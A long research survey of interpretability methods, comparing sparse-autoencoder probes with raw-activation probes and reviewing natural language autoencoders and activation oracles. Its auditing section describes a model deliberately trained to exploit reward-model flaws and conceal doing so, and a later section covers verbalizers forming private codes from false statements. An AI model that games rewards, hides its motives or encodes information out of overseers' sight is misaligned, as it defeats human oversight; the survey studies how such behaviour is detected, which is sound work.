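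In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied, on average, only 30 percent of a neuron's total feature input. Adding a penalty on the other features during training raised that share to 60 percent with almost no loss in reconstruction. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in the model's second layer, the crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty preserved 63 percent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 percent for the ordinary crosscoder.

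Training can make interactions simpler, and each run took less than three hours on one GPU. The bounds are useful for a single MLP layer, the part of a transformer block that contains these neurons. For the whole model, the errors are still too large for the bounds to guarantee anything useful, even though the model is small.

### Measuring an explanation by its length in bits

Description length, which Ayonrinde and co-authors used to compare dictionaries, also applies to a model's computation. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) define representation complexity as the number of bits needed to describe a model's parts and how they are connected. Their example is a linear model that reads 64 features and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection.

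| Version of the model | Weights | Parts and connections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 4 × 64 table of weights | 256 | 3 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate animal and colour outputs that share an intermediate step | 208 | 10 | 1,824 bits |
| The same, but colour no longer uses the shared step | 200 | 9 | 1,744 bits |

In the last version, 32 features determine the animal and the other 32 determine the colour. This description is shorter and also shows that the two computations are independent.

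The saving depends on how many bits each part or connection takes. Above about 75 bits, the single table would be the shortest description. The bit count can therefore reverse the direction of the change, which Gauderis and colleagues say matters more than the exact numbers. The saving from the last step is more certain, because that step removes both weights and connections.

A shorter description also has to be understandable. Gauderis and colleagues define a second quantity, interpretation complexity, as the difficulty of relating the parts to human concepts. Rewriting a model improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation. In the example, rewriting saves 352 bits, so it improves the explanation unless the new parts take over 352 more bits to interpret. This condition states precisely what it would mean for re-encoding to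 reduce the work rather than move it, but nobody yet has a good way to measure interpretation complexity. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to models that people are likely to understand, which requires knowing what people find easy to understand.

### Features of the data or of the model

All these methods assume that the dictionary divides activations in a way that suits the model's computation. Chughtai and Bushnaq question this in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed* (2025), a post written at Apollo Research. They argue that analysing one layer's activations in isolation tends to find "features of the activations", which describe statistical patterns, and can miss "features of the model", which the model's computations use.

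Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. Training for sparsity favours one feature for each combination, just as it favours a single "labrador dog" feature over separate "labrador" and "dog" features. This makes the codes sparser but the circuit larger. With ten colours and ten shapes, there are 100 features instead of 20, and a later unit that responds to red needs links from ten features instead of one.

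In another example, a layer uses ten neurons to approximate x², and later layers use only the one weighted sum that gives the answer. The other nine dimensions of the layer's activations are by-products of the calculation. An SAE trained on those activations is given no information about which direction later layers use, so it may find several features that all seem related to x, none of which is x².

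The data can also have structure that the model ignores. If every input (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, a dictionary may find features for different segments of the curve, even if the model treats x and y as unrelated. Heap and colleagues found easily described features in random networks, which supports this concern.

One commenter replied that researchers can test whether the model uses a feature by changing the feature and observing the output. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that this gives some evidence. But changing a direction that is only close to one the model uses may have much the same effect, and researchers often don't know exactly what effect to expect. They also run the test after training, so they can use it to reject a poor feature but not to find a better one.

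Another commenter argued that a dictionary is a translation into human terms and doesn't have to match the model's own divisions. An analyst can add the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to get the effect of red, the commenter said, so nothing essential is lost. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same argument would justify using raw neurons, which represent the activation perfectly. They thought the whole task was to find the right way to combine them. The commenter replied that named concepts are much more useful than unnamed neurons, even if their structure is wrong.

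The reply is convincing for someone who wants to know which concepts are present, but less so for someone studying circuits, because every poorly chosen division adds links to find, test and read. The objection doesn't prove that dictionaries fail for circuits, and Chughtai and Bushnaq say this is why they wrote "may be doomed".

One proposal is to give the training method more information about the computation, for example by using several layers at once. Transcoders and crosscoders do this, but they only partly solve the problem. If a layer only rotates data that lie on a curve, a transcoder can still learn features for segments of the curve and predict their rotated versions, even though the model makes no use of the curve.

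Researchers could also decompose the weights directly, since the weights contain the entire computation, and Apollo Research was trying this when the post appeared. But a model has many more weights than activations. Gemma 2 9B has about 8.3 billion weights outside its embedding table and about 150,000 activation values per token, counting one activation vector at each of its 42 layers. Researchers also can't tell from the weights alone what the inputs mean. As another commenter pointed out, someone who understood every weight of a classifier that separates A from B would still need to find out what A and B are to know whether it is safe.

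## Tests of probes on raw and re-encoded activations

Explaining how a model reaches its output requires a circuit, but a probe is enough for the many readers who only want to know whether a text contains a certain thing, such as spam or a threat. A probe can take either raw activations or an SAE's codes as input, so probing directly tests whether re-encoding saves a reader any work.

There were good reasons to expect a probe on a dictionary's codes to need fewer labels and fewer inputs than a probe on raw activations. With only a few labelled examples, many different settings of a raw probe's weights classify all of them correctly. If the dictionary has a feature for spam, a spam probe on its codes only needs to find that feature. It should also work better on new kinds of text, because it would rely on the concept itself and not on whatever happened to accompany it in the training examples.

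### A contest on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues assembled their 113 tasks to test this prediction. Each task is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether one sentence follows from another. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the probe's only input is the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

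The researchers trained each SAE probe as a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. These features came from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. On the raw activations they tried five methods: logistic regression, regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees), and a small neural network. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

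With so many probes per task, some SAE probe will often score best by luck. The researchers therefore simulated having to choose a method before seeing the test data, a design they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they picked the method for probing raw activations that had the best validation score and recorded its test score. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the choice. The change in test score measures how much access to an SAE helps.

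Adding SAE probes to the candidates can lower the test score. Suppose the best raw probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. Someone who picks the probe with the higher validation score would choose the SAE probe and score 0.01 lower on the test. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

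Some design choices favoured the raw probes. The researchers chose layer 20 because raw probes did best there, and they used five methods for raw probes but only one for SAE probes. Other choices favoured the SAEs, since the researchers chose the SAE settings partly by test scores and broke ties in their favour. The best raw probe also did better than the best SAE probe in a direct comparison. On Llama 3.1 8B, SAE probes did better on a few tasks but again brought no overall gain.

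The prediction about fewer inputs did better. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.999, as good as a raw probe with all 3,584 inputs. The best single feature scored 0.968 for fake news and 0.907 for spam, compared with 1.000 and 0.999 for the raw probe. But on almost every task the score kept rising, usually smoothly, as the researchers added features, up to the 512 they tried. Most of these concepts were therefore spread over many features, which one would not expect from a dictionary that isolates them.

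### Few labels, wrong labels and unfamiliar text

Kantamneni and colleagues had not expected much from SAEs when labels were plentiful, since a raw probe can then find a good direction without help. They expected the advantage to appear in harder conditions. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, and flipped up to half of the labels. In some of these settings the procedure chose SAE probes for as many as 40 tasks, yet they brought no meaningful improvement on average in any of them. (For flipped labels the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because wrong labels would also have spoiled the choice between methods.)

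One likely reason is that choosing features also takes labels. Suppose 500 features unrelated to the question are each active on a fifth of all texts. With three positive and three negative examples, about two of them will by chance be active on every positive and no negative. Distinguishing them from the right feature takes more examples.

There are also ways to train probes on fewer labels without a dictionary. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used one to ten positive examples to train probes that detect spam and dishonest answers. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, which are usually easy to get, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Having a language model write extra spam helped about as much as doubling the number of real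 examples. SAE probes did have one advantage, in that they kept improving when synthetic examples brought the total to twenty times the original number, while linear probes levelled off.

To test robustness, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered texts. They changed the language in three tasks and, in three others about historical figures, altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. The last two used harder versions of grammar and logical inference tests. SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that SAE probes were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. This was one reason the team made SAE research a lower priority.

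The best feature for the "living room" task scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations of the same texts. The researchers then checked the phrase in 15 other languages, and the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. It detected an English phrase, although its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", suggests that it detects a concept.

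### What the feature descriptions added

Kantamneni and colleagues used three of the altered tasks to test whether feature descriptions help a reader remove accidental features from a probe. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank each probe's eight features by how relevant their descriptions sounded. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on altered text by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but did not help on the third. Both gains were much smaller than the loss from altering the text.

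The descriptions were also unreliable. For "living room", o1 ranked the feature for scientific experiments last, as most people would. On the French texts, that feature scored 0.648, slightly higher than the feature for living rooms. The researchers did not find out why, but suggest that either the description was wrong or the test texts had some quirk. In another task, the feature that best identified places in Italy, with an AUC of 0.989, was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

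Descriptions were more useful for finding faults in the datasets. In one task, which involves distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from a person's, a single feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. But the feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and people's more often in a space, so a probe could do well by detecting only the final character.

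They later reached the same conclusion without an SAE by running the raw probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and listing the highest-scoring tokens, which were mostly punctuation. This takes more work than looking up a feature on Neuronpedia, and it shows only what the probe responds to overall. An SAE probe divides its score among separate features, so a reader might also notice a weaker flaw.

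A second case involved CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that linguists have labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to activate on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with CoLA's labels were ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression on the raw activations found similar labeling errors.

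On the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled, the single feature was more accurate than the raw probe. This is weaker evidence for the feature than it seems, because any classifier that follows CoLA's labels less closely does better where those labels are wrong. Even random guessing would get half of those sentences right. Over all the sentences, the feature and the raw probe were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

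### Why a good reconstruction can make a poor probe

The simplest explanation for these results is that an SAE discards part of the activation. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) showed that the usual measures of an SAE are not enough to identify which part, because two SAEs can have the same reconstruction error and the same number of active features but preserve the answers to different questions.

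Take two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). SAE A rebuilds them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and SAE B as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one feature per activation, and both have a total squared error of 0.25. Now train a linear probe to output 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, with a penalty on large weights:

| Probe trained on | Output for the first activation |
|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.50 |
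| SAE B's reconstructions | 0.50 |
| SAE A's reconstructions | 0.69 |

Only SAE A changes the probe's answer. If the probe has to output 1 for the second activation instead, only SAE B changes it. In this example, the changed answer happens to be closer to the target. If SAE A had shrunk the coordinate to 0.5, its squared error would still be 0.25, but the probe's output would have dropped to 0.2.

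Dropping a weak direction also adds little squared error. If activations have a hundred times as much variance along one direction as along another, dropping the strong direction adds a hundred times as much squared error as dropping the weak one. But a probe can read a weak direction by giving it a larger weight. With a moderate penalty on weights, Deshpande's formula for the harm to an average linear readout gives 0.98 for dropping the strong direction and 0.25 for dropping the weak one, a ratio of only about four. An SAE may therefore lose a weak signal that a probe on raw activations could have used.

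Deshpande added a term to SAE training that penalises differences between probes fitted to the original activations and probes fitted to the reconstructions. In three pairs of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, this reduced the differences by 10.6 to 11.4 percent without increasing the reconstruction error, but each training step took 21 percent longer. The differences were clearly smaller for about two thirds of the random questions tried and clearly larger for about a tenth. With the new reconstructions, the model was also 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, where it has to supply the right name.

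The new training did not produce better features for probing. On the 113 tasks, probes limited to five features had an AUC about 0.004 lower than with ordinary training. The difference is tiny and comes from a single pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M. A code can preserve the information about a concept without concentrating it in a few features.

Losing information and spreading it across features are separate problems, and *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) measured both in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. The scores are F1, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. For helices, a common shape in proteins, a probe on the raw activations scored 0.85 and the best single feature scored 0.73. For strands, another common shape, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. A probe on all the features together recovered about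 97 percent of the raw-activation probe's score in the main part of the model and about 82 percent in the part that generates the structure. In the main part, then, re-encoding kept nearly all the information, and most of the loss came from reading only one feature.

Badly chosen tasks or labels do not fully explain the gap, because it also appears in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations whose true features are known. Raw probes detected the most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. The raw probes had up to 2 million activations to learn from, so this comparison provides little evidence about cases where labels are scarce. Newer SAE designs have not closed the gap on real models. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time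 that was not statistically significant.

Part of the benefit of probing with a few features may not require a dictionary. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested activations after removing their "quiet" directions, without training an SAE. On SAEBench, probes restricted to a few coordinates did better on these reshaped activations than on raw ones. On a second benchmark, SAE Probes, the two were about equal at one layer, and the reshaped activations did slightly better at another. Raw coordinates are a weak comparison for probes limited to a few inputs, because a better choice of axes helps such probes even without a dictionary.

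### Reading every token

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a dataset about biological weapons. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the advantage came from using more of the text. The Anthropic probes used each feature's highest strength across all tokens, a step called max-pooling, while most probes use only the last token.

Max-pooling works better on features than on raw coordinates. Suppose a text has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The tokens score 1.8 and 2.4, so the feature's maximum is 2.4. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate first gives (3, 3), an activation that neither token had, which scores 4.2.

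A fair comparison therefore needs a raw probe that can also read every token. Kantamneni and colleagues used an attention probe, which learns one list of weights for deciding how much each token matters and another for scoring it. The share of tasks on which an SAE probe won changed as follows:

| SAE probe | Raw probe | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
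| Last token or max-pooled, chosen in validation | Last token or attention, chosen in validation | 8.7% |

Over half of the apparent advantage disappeared. The attention probe also needs much less arithmetic than an SAE probe. On Gemma 2 9B, it takes 7,168 multiplications per token, while computing just the 128 features for an SAE probe takes about 459,000.

Tillman and Mossing got better results with SAEs. On GPT-4o, max-pooled SAE probes beat raw last-token probes at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. For harassment, ten features were enough to be competitive when training data was plentiful. But on the sentiment of film reviews, max-pooled SAE probes did worse than last-token probes when labels were scarce, probably because the last token already summarises the sentiment and the other tokens add noise.

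The comparison did not include attention probes, so some of the advantage may again come from reading every token. Another result also suggests this, since pooling the feature scores before applying the threshold worked just as well as pooling them afterwards. An SAE needs its thresholds to help a linear probe on a single activation, but they were not the source of the advantage here, where taking the maximum over tokens already adds a nonlinear step.

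The SAE also took about 144 billion tokens to train, and its probes generalized less well to unfamiliar text than raw probes in two of four tests. The method that needed the fewest labels was to add a question about the category to the text and then probe the last token's raw activation. That takes extra computation for each question, so Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes mainly for monitors that must run without it. Probes on Barin-Pacela and colleagues' codes, which are computed separately for each activation, also beat raw probes on average, but by less than 0.2 percentage points.

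### SAE probes in production

The clearest positive result comes from a system at the Japanese internet company Rakuten, which uses SAE probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents so it can remove them before further processing. In its 2025 report *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, Goodfire, the interpretability company that built the system, calls it the first known enterprise use of SAEs for this kind of safeguard.

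The developers could not train on customers' messages for privacy reasons, so they trained every probe on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested it on real ones. The SAE probe found more of the personal details in the real messages than the raw probes did, including attention probes, and its performance dropped less between synthetic and real text. It also generally held up better when the developers corrupted some of the training labels. These results are consistent with the kind of robustness originally predicted.

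Goodfire offers several possible reasons for the difference from earlier results. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other tests. The dictionary was small, with only eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions. The probes classified single tokens instead of whole texts, and much of the text was Japanese, which the model, Llama 3.1 8B, does not officially support. On clean English data, the SAE probes did not outperform the raw ones. The experiments did not distinguish between these explanations, so it is hard to predict where else SAE probes would outperform raw ones.

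Goodfire also reports that its probe cost 10 to 500 times less than prompting a large language model to do the same job with similar accuracy. Probes on raw activations offer most of that saving too, because it comes from reading a small model's activations instead of generating text with a large one. The SAE encoder adds about 134 million multiplications per token, roughly 2 percent of the computation needed to run the full Llama 3.1 8B model.

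A small language model that the developers fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probe on one measure and beat it on another. Tillman and Mossing also mention that a much smaller moderation model, trained on more data, did as well as their best probes or slightly better. A specialised model may therefore be the better choice for a single fixed question. Probes, whether on raw activations or SAE features, become attractive when a company has many questions, because it can add a probe for a new question without retraining anything else.

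### Looking for concepts nobody has named

In all these tests, the researchers knew from the start what they wanted to detect. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong use for an SAE, because there are many good ways to detect a known concept. It is much harder to list concepts that might answer an open question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and an SAE provides such a list.

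In one experiment on which headlines get clicks, researchers turned each headline into an embedding, a vector that summarises the whole text, and trained an SAE on these vectors. They picked out the features that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models, word counts or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

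Unreliable features can also be useful for discovery. Suppose a feature for protests responds to only 60 percent of the headlines about protests, which makes it a poor detector. A researcher who reads its description can still have a person or a language model mark every headline about protests, then test the hypothesis on those marks. The SAE's errors don't affect that test. A misleading feature leads to one wasted check but doesn't make the final answer wrong.

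The distinction between detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones explains much of the evidence. In the Boltz-1 work, single features were poor detectors of known protein shapes, but a companion study found features for functional patterns missing from a standard protein database. The distinction also fits the two faulty datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed both faults through SAE features and only afterwards showed that raw probes could reveal them, and a baseline is easier to design once the fault is known. Rakuten's probes are an exception, since they detect known categories and still benefited from an SAE. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts, and that some researchers consider these the more important problem.

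Probing benchmarks measure accuracy at a given number of labels, but not how long a person takes to reach a first good hypothesis, which is the effort that matters most in discovery. The headline experiment measured the quality of the hypotheses but not the time taken to reach them. A direct test would give two groups the same unexplained data, give an SAE to only one group, and time how long each takes to find a good hypothesis. The audits in the next section come closer to this test.

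Discovery also depends on whether a dictionary's concepts reappear in other training runs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models. About 70 percent of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, far more than the 30 percent that Paulo and Belrose found between training runs. Some broad concepts disappeared at middle sizes, as their features split into narrower ones, and returned alongside the narrow ones in the largest dictionaries. However, the smaller dictionaries contain mostly common concepts, which are the easiest to find again, and a researcher looking for something unknown may need a rare one.

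## Translating activations into sentences

Even with a labelled dictionary, a researcher has to work out what a list of active features means as a whole, so several groups have trained language models to translate activations directly into ordinary sentences. Sentences are the easiest format for people to read, but the encoder has to do far more work to produce them, and someone has to check whether they are true.

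### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the best-known method for translating activations into sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. The two models correspond to the encoder and decoder of an SAE, with text in place of the sparse code.

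Training has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model might be thinking about at the point where each snippet ends.
2. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
3. The verbalizer then writes several explanations of each new activation, and the reconstructor turns each explanation back into an activation. The smaller the squared error, the higher the explanation's reward.
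4. Training makes high-reward explanations more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original writing style. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the new explanations.

Suppose three explanations of the same activation give errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Their average is 0.4, so training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. This stage needs no labels, because the activation itself is the target.

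Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

```
FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructor) / (average error of always guessing the mean)
```

The supervised stage typically brings the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Some early runs without the supervised stage produced garbled text even as the FVE rose.

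An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples where someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

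### The work behind one explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list expense among the method's main limitations. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and each token takes a full pass through a model as large as the one under study. For a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, with activations from two thirds of the way through, the arithmetic is roughly as follows:

| Operation on one activation | Multiplications |
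|---|---|
| Linear probe | 3,584 |
| SAE encoder with 16,384 features | 59 million |
| Producing the activation | 5.5 billion |
| Writing a 500-token explanation | 4.2 trillion |

The explanation takes about 750 times as much computation as producing the activation, and about 70,000 times as much as the SAE encoder. Even an explanation limited to 150 tokens would take more than 200 times as much as producing the activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. They also rule out using NLAs on every token during a model's training, although probes or SAEs might be practical for that.

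The one-off training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The resulting NLA covers only one layer. Its verbalizer is as large as the original model, and its reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one it reconstructs.

If a probe could answer the same questions, asking more of them does not recover the computation spent translating an activation into sentences. A language model needs billions of multiplications to read the explanation and answer each question, far more than a probe needs. Any advantage has to come from saving people's time, needing fewer labelled examples, or noticing something that nobody had thought to ask about.

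### An audit with and without explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the last of these by giving AI agents different tools to investigate the same model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which estimates how much people will like an answer. The Haiku model had been trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 flaws that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. It had then learned to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

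The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not just list the model's odd habits. The win rates for the first row come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3 percent to between 12 and 15 percent |
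| Pretraining data, including the invented documents | No benefit, since search alone did well |
| All training data | Wins increased |

SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for flaws in reward models. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents. This time, both the SAE and the NLA were trained only on generic text. The NLA still had one advantage, because it started as a copy of the altered model and so started with what that model had learned about the fictional study.

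Text search worked well because the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the data did worse than those with only the pretraining data, apparently because they expected the cause to lie in later training stages and looked mainly there. An auditor who has the right data may therefore learn more from text search than from an NLA. But the data may be unavailable, or no particular document may be responsible.

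Even with an NLA, investigators without the training data failed about six in seven audits. The choice of layer also mattered, because NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not reward models. The researchers instead used a layer just before the middle, where earlier work had found a relevant feature. Someone without that knowledge might have to train NLAs on several layers. Because the investigators were language models, the experiment does not measure how much time an NLA would save a person.

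### Answering questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers a particular question instead of writing a general description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models to read a prompt containing a few placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a text is positive. At each placeholder, they add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

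```
h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖
```

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 10), the result is (3, 9).

The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions a chatbot received, others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest are requests for the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3 8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B, much less than the NLA for Gemma 3 27B required. Answers can also be short. If a question and its answer total 40 tokens, an oracle can answer about a dozen such questions with the computation an NLA uses for one 500-token explanation.

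Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models whose outputs hint at a secret word without including it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that uses a model's internals. Oracles did at least as well as such tools on all four of the study's main tasks, and on three they also matched or beat methods that only prompt the model. But the oracles were often wrong, and their answers did not indicate when they were uncertain.

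The question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence, and that nobody would have thought to ask about it. Their own oracles' scores shifted by up to 10 percent when they reworded the questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles' answers were less vague and contained less invented material after several changes to training, the most important of which was a better set of conversations.

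NLA training might still be useful preparation for an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning verbalizers to answer questions. The fine-tuned verbalizers did better than a model with no earlier training in reading activations, but more reinforcement learning did not consistently improve them. Models first trained on a simpler task, reproducing the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation, often did about as well and took less computation to train. On one test, though, the models trained most on this task output attempted reconstructions of the preceding text instead of answering the question.

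### Invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about a performer called Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described the sentence as being about a performer's real name, but gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, then as Scott Gellell, then as Tracy Ellzell.

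Lek and colleagues had a language model split explanations into separate claims and check each one against the text. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76 to 93 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted. These figures overstate the error rate somewhat, since a correct claim about what the model plans to write next would count as unsupported if the text did not imply it. The explanations were still informative enough for another language model, which saw only the explanation, to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time.

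Further training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims from their NLAs for Claude stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains why good reconstruction does not require true descriptions. If a verbalizer always wrote "Portugal" for texts about greyhounds, and only for those texts, the reconstructor could learn that the word stood for greyhounds and reproduce the activation. The word would identify the activation without describing it. This is another case where an encoder and its reader are flexible enough to succeed for the wrong reasons.

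A study that Lek and colleagues cite came close to this in practice. The researchers started one NLA from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary NLA, although less than 1 percent of its claims were plausible. Only 7.6 percent of the ordinary NLA's claims were plausible, down from 21 percent before reinforcement learning. Training did remove irrelevant material. When every initial summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

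Two tests seem to disagree about which words the reconstructor relies on. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one specific claim at a time in explanations from an NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. Only about 2 percent of these changes noticeably harmed the reconstruction, though the test probably misses some harmful changes. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, a LessWrong post, describes a test that replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation at once. On an NLA for a larger Qwen model, this lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the general topic and style lowered it by 0.072. Both results could hold if the details convey overlapping information, so that the remaining details make up for the loss of any single one.

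The same post describes adding a reward for names and numbers that appear in the original text. The share of such details rose from 12 to 42 percent, and reconstruction did not get worse. The reward makes the explanations more trustworthy, but it also encourages the verbalizer to repeat text the reader already has.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction reward instead. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right, and is correctly described as "horizontal". Left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the best single guess is the same with or without the explanation, and the ordinary reward gives it no credit. Their Flow-NLA rewards explanations that help a model remove noise from a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the model can use "horizontal" to choose right. On Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the share of unsupported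 claims from 78 to 61 percent and kept the explanations about as informative.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an explanation's claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than its claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Checking for recurrence takes more computation because each token needs its own explanation.

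### Private codes and repeated input

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that only they can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests the information was in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

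That test would miss a code made of false statements, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the false statements. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial models, where the true content of every activation was known. The codes showed up when a separately trained reconstructor replaced the original, which had depended on 53 to 89 percent of the claims in the affected positions. The replacement depended on only 8 to 23 percent. Nobody has shown that large NLAs use such codes, but checking requires training another reconstructor.

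An explanation can also be accurate but reveal nothing new, if it only repeats what the model has just read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods of turning activations into text for this problem. Over six tasks, such as naming the currency a country uses, the better method got 64 percent of the answers right on Llama 3.1 8B, and so did the same language model when it saw only the input text. On Ministral 8B, the language model did better with the text alone, getting 68 percent right compared with 61 percent for the method. In further tests, the model translating the activations often answered from its own knowledge when the model under study lacked the relevant fact.

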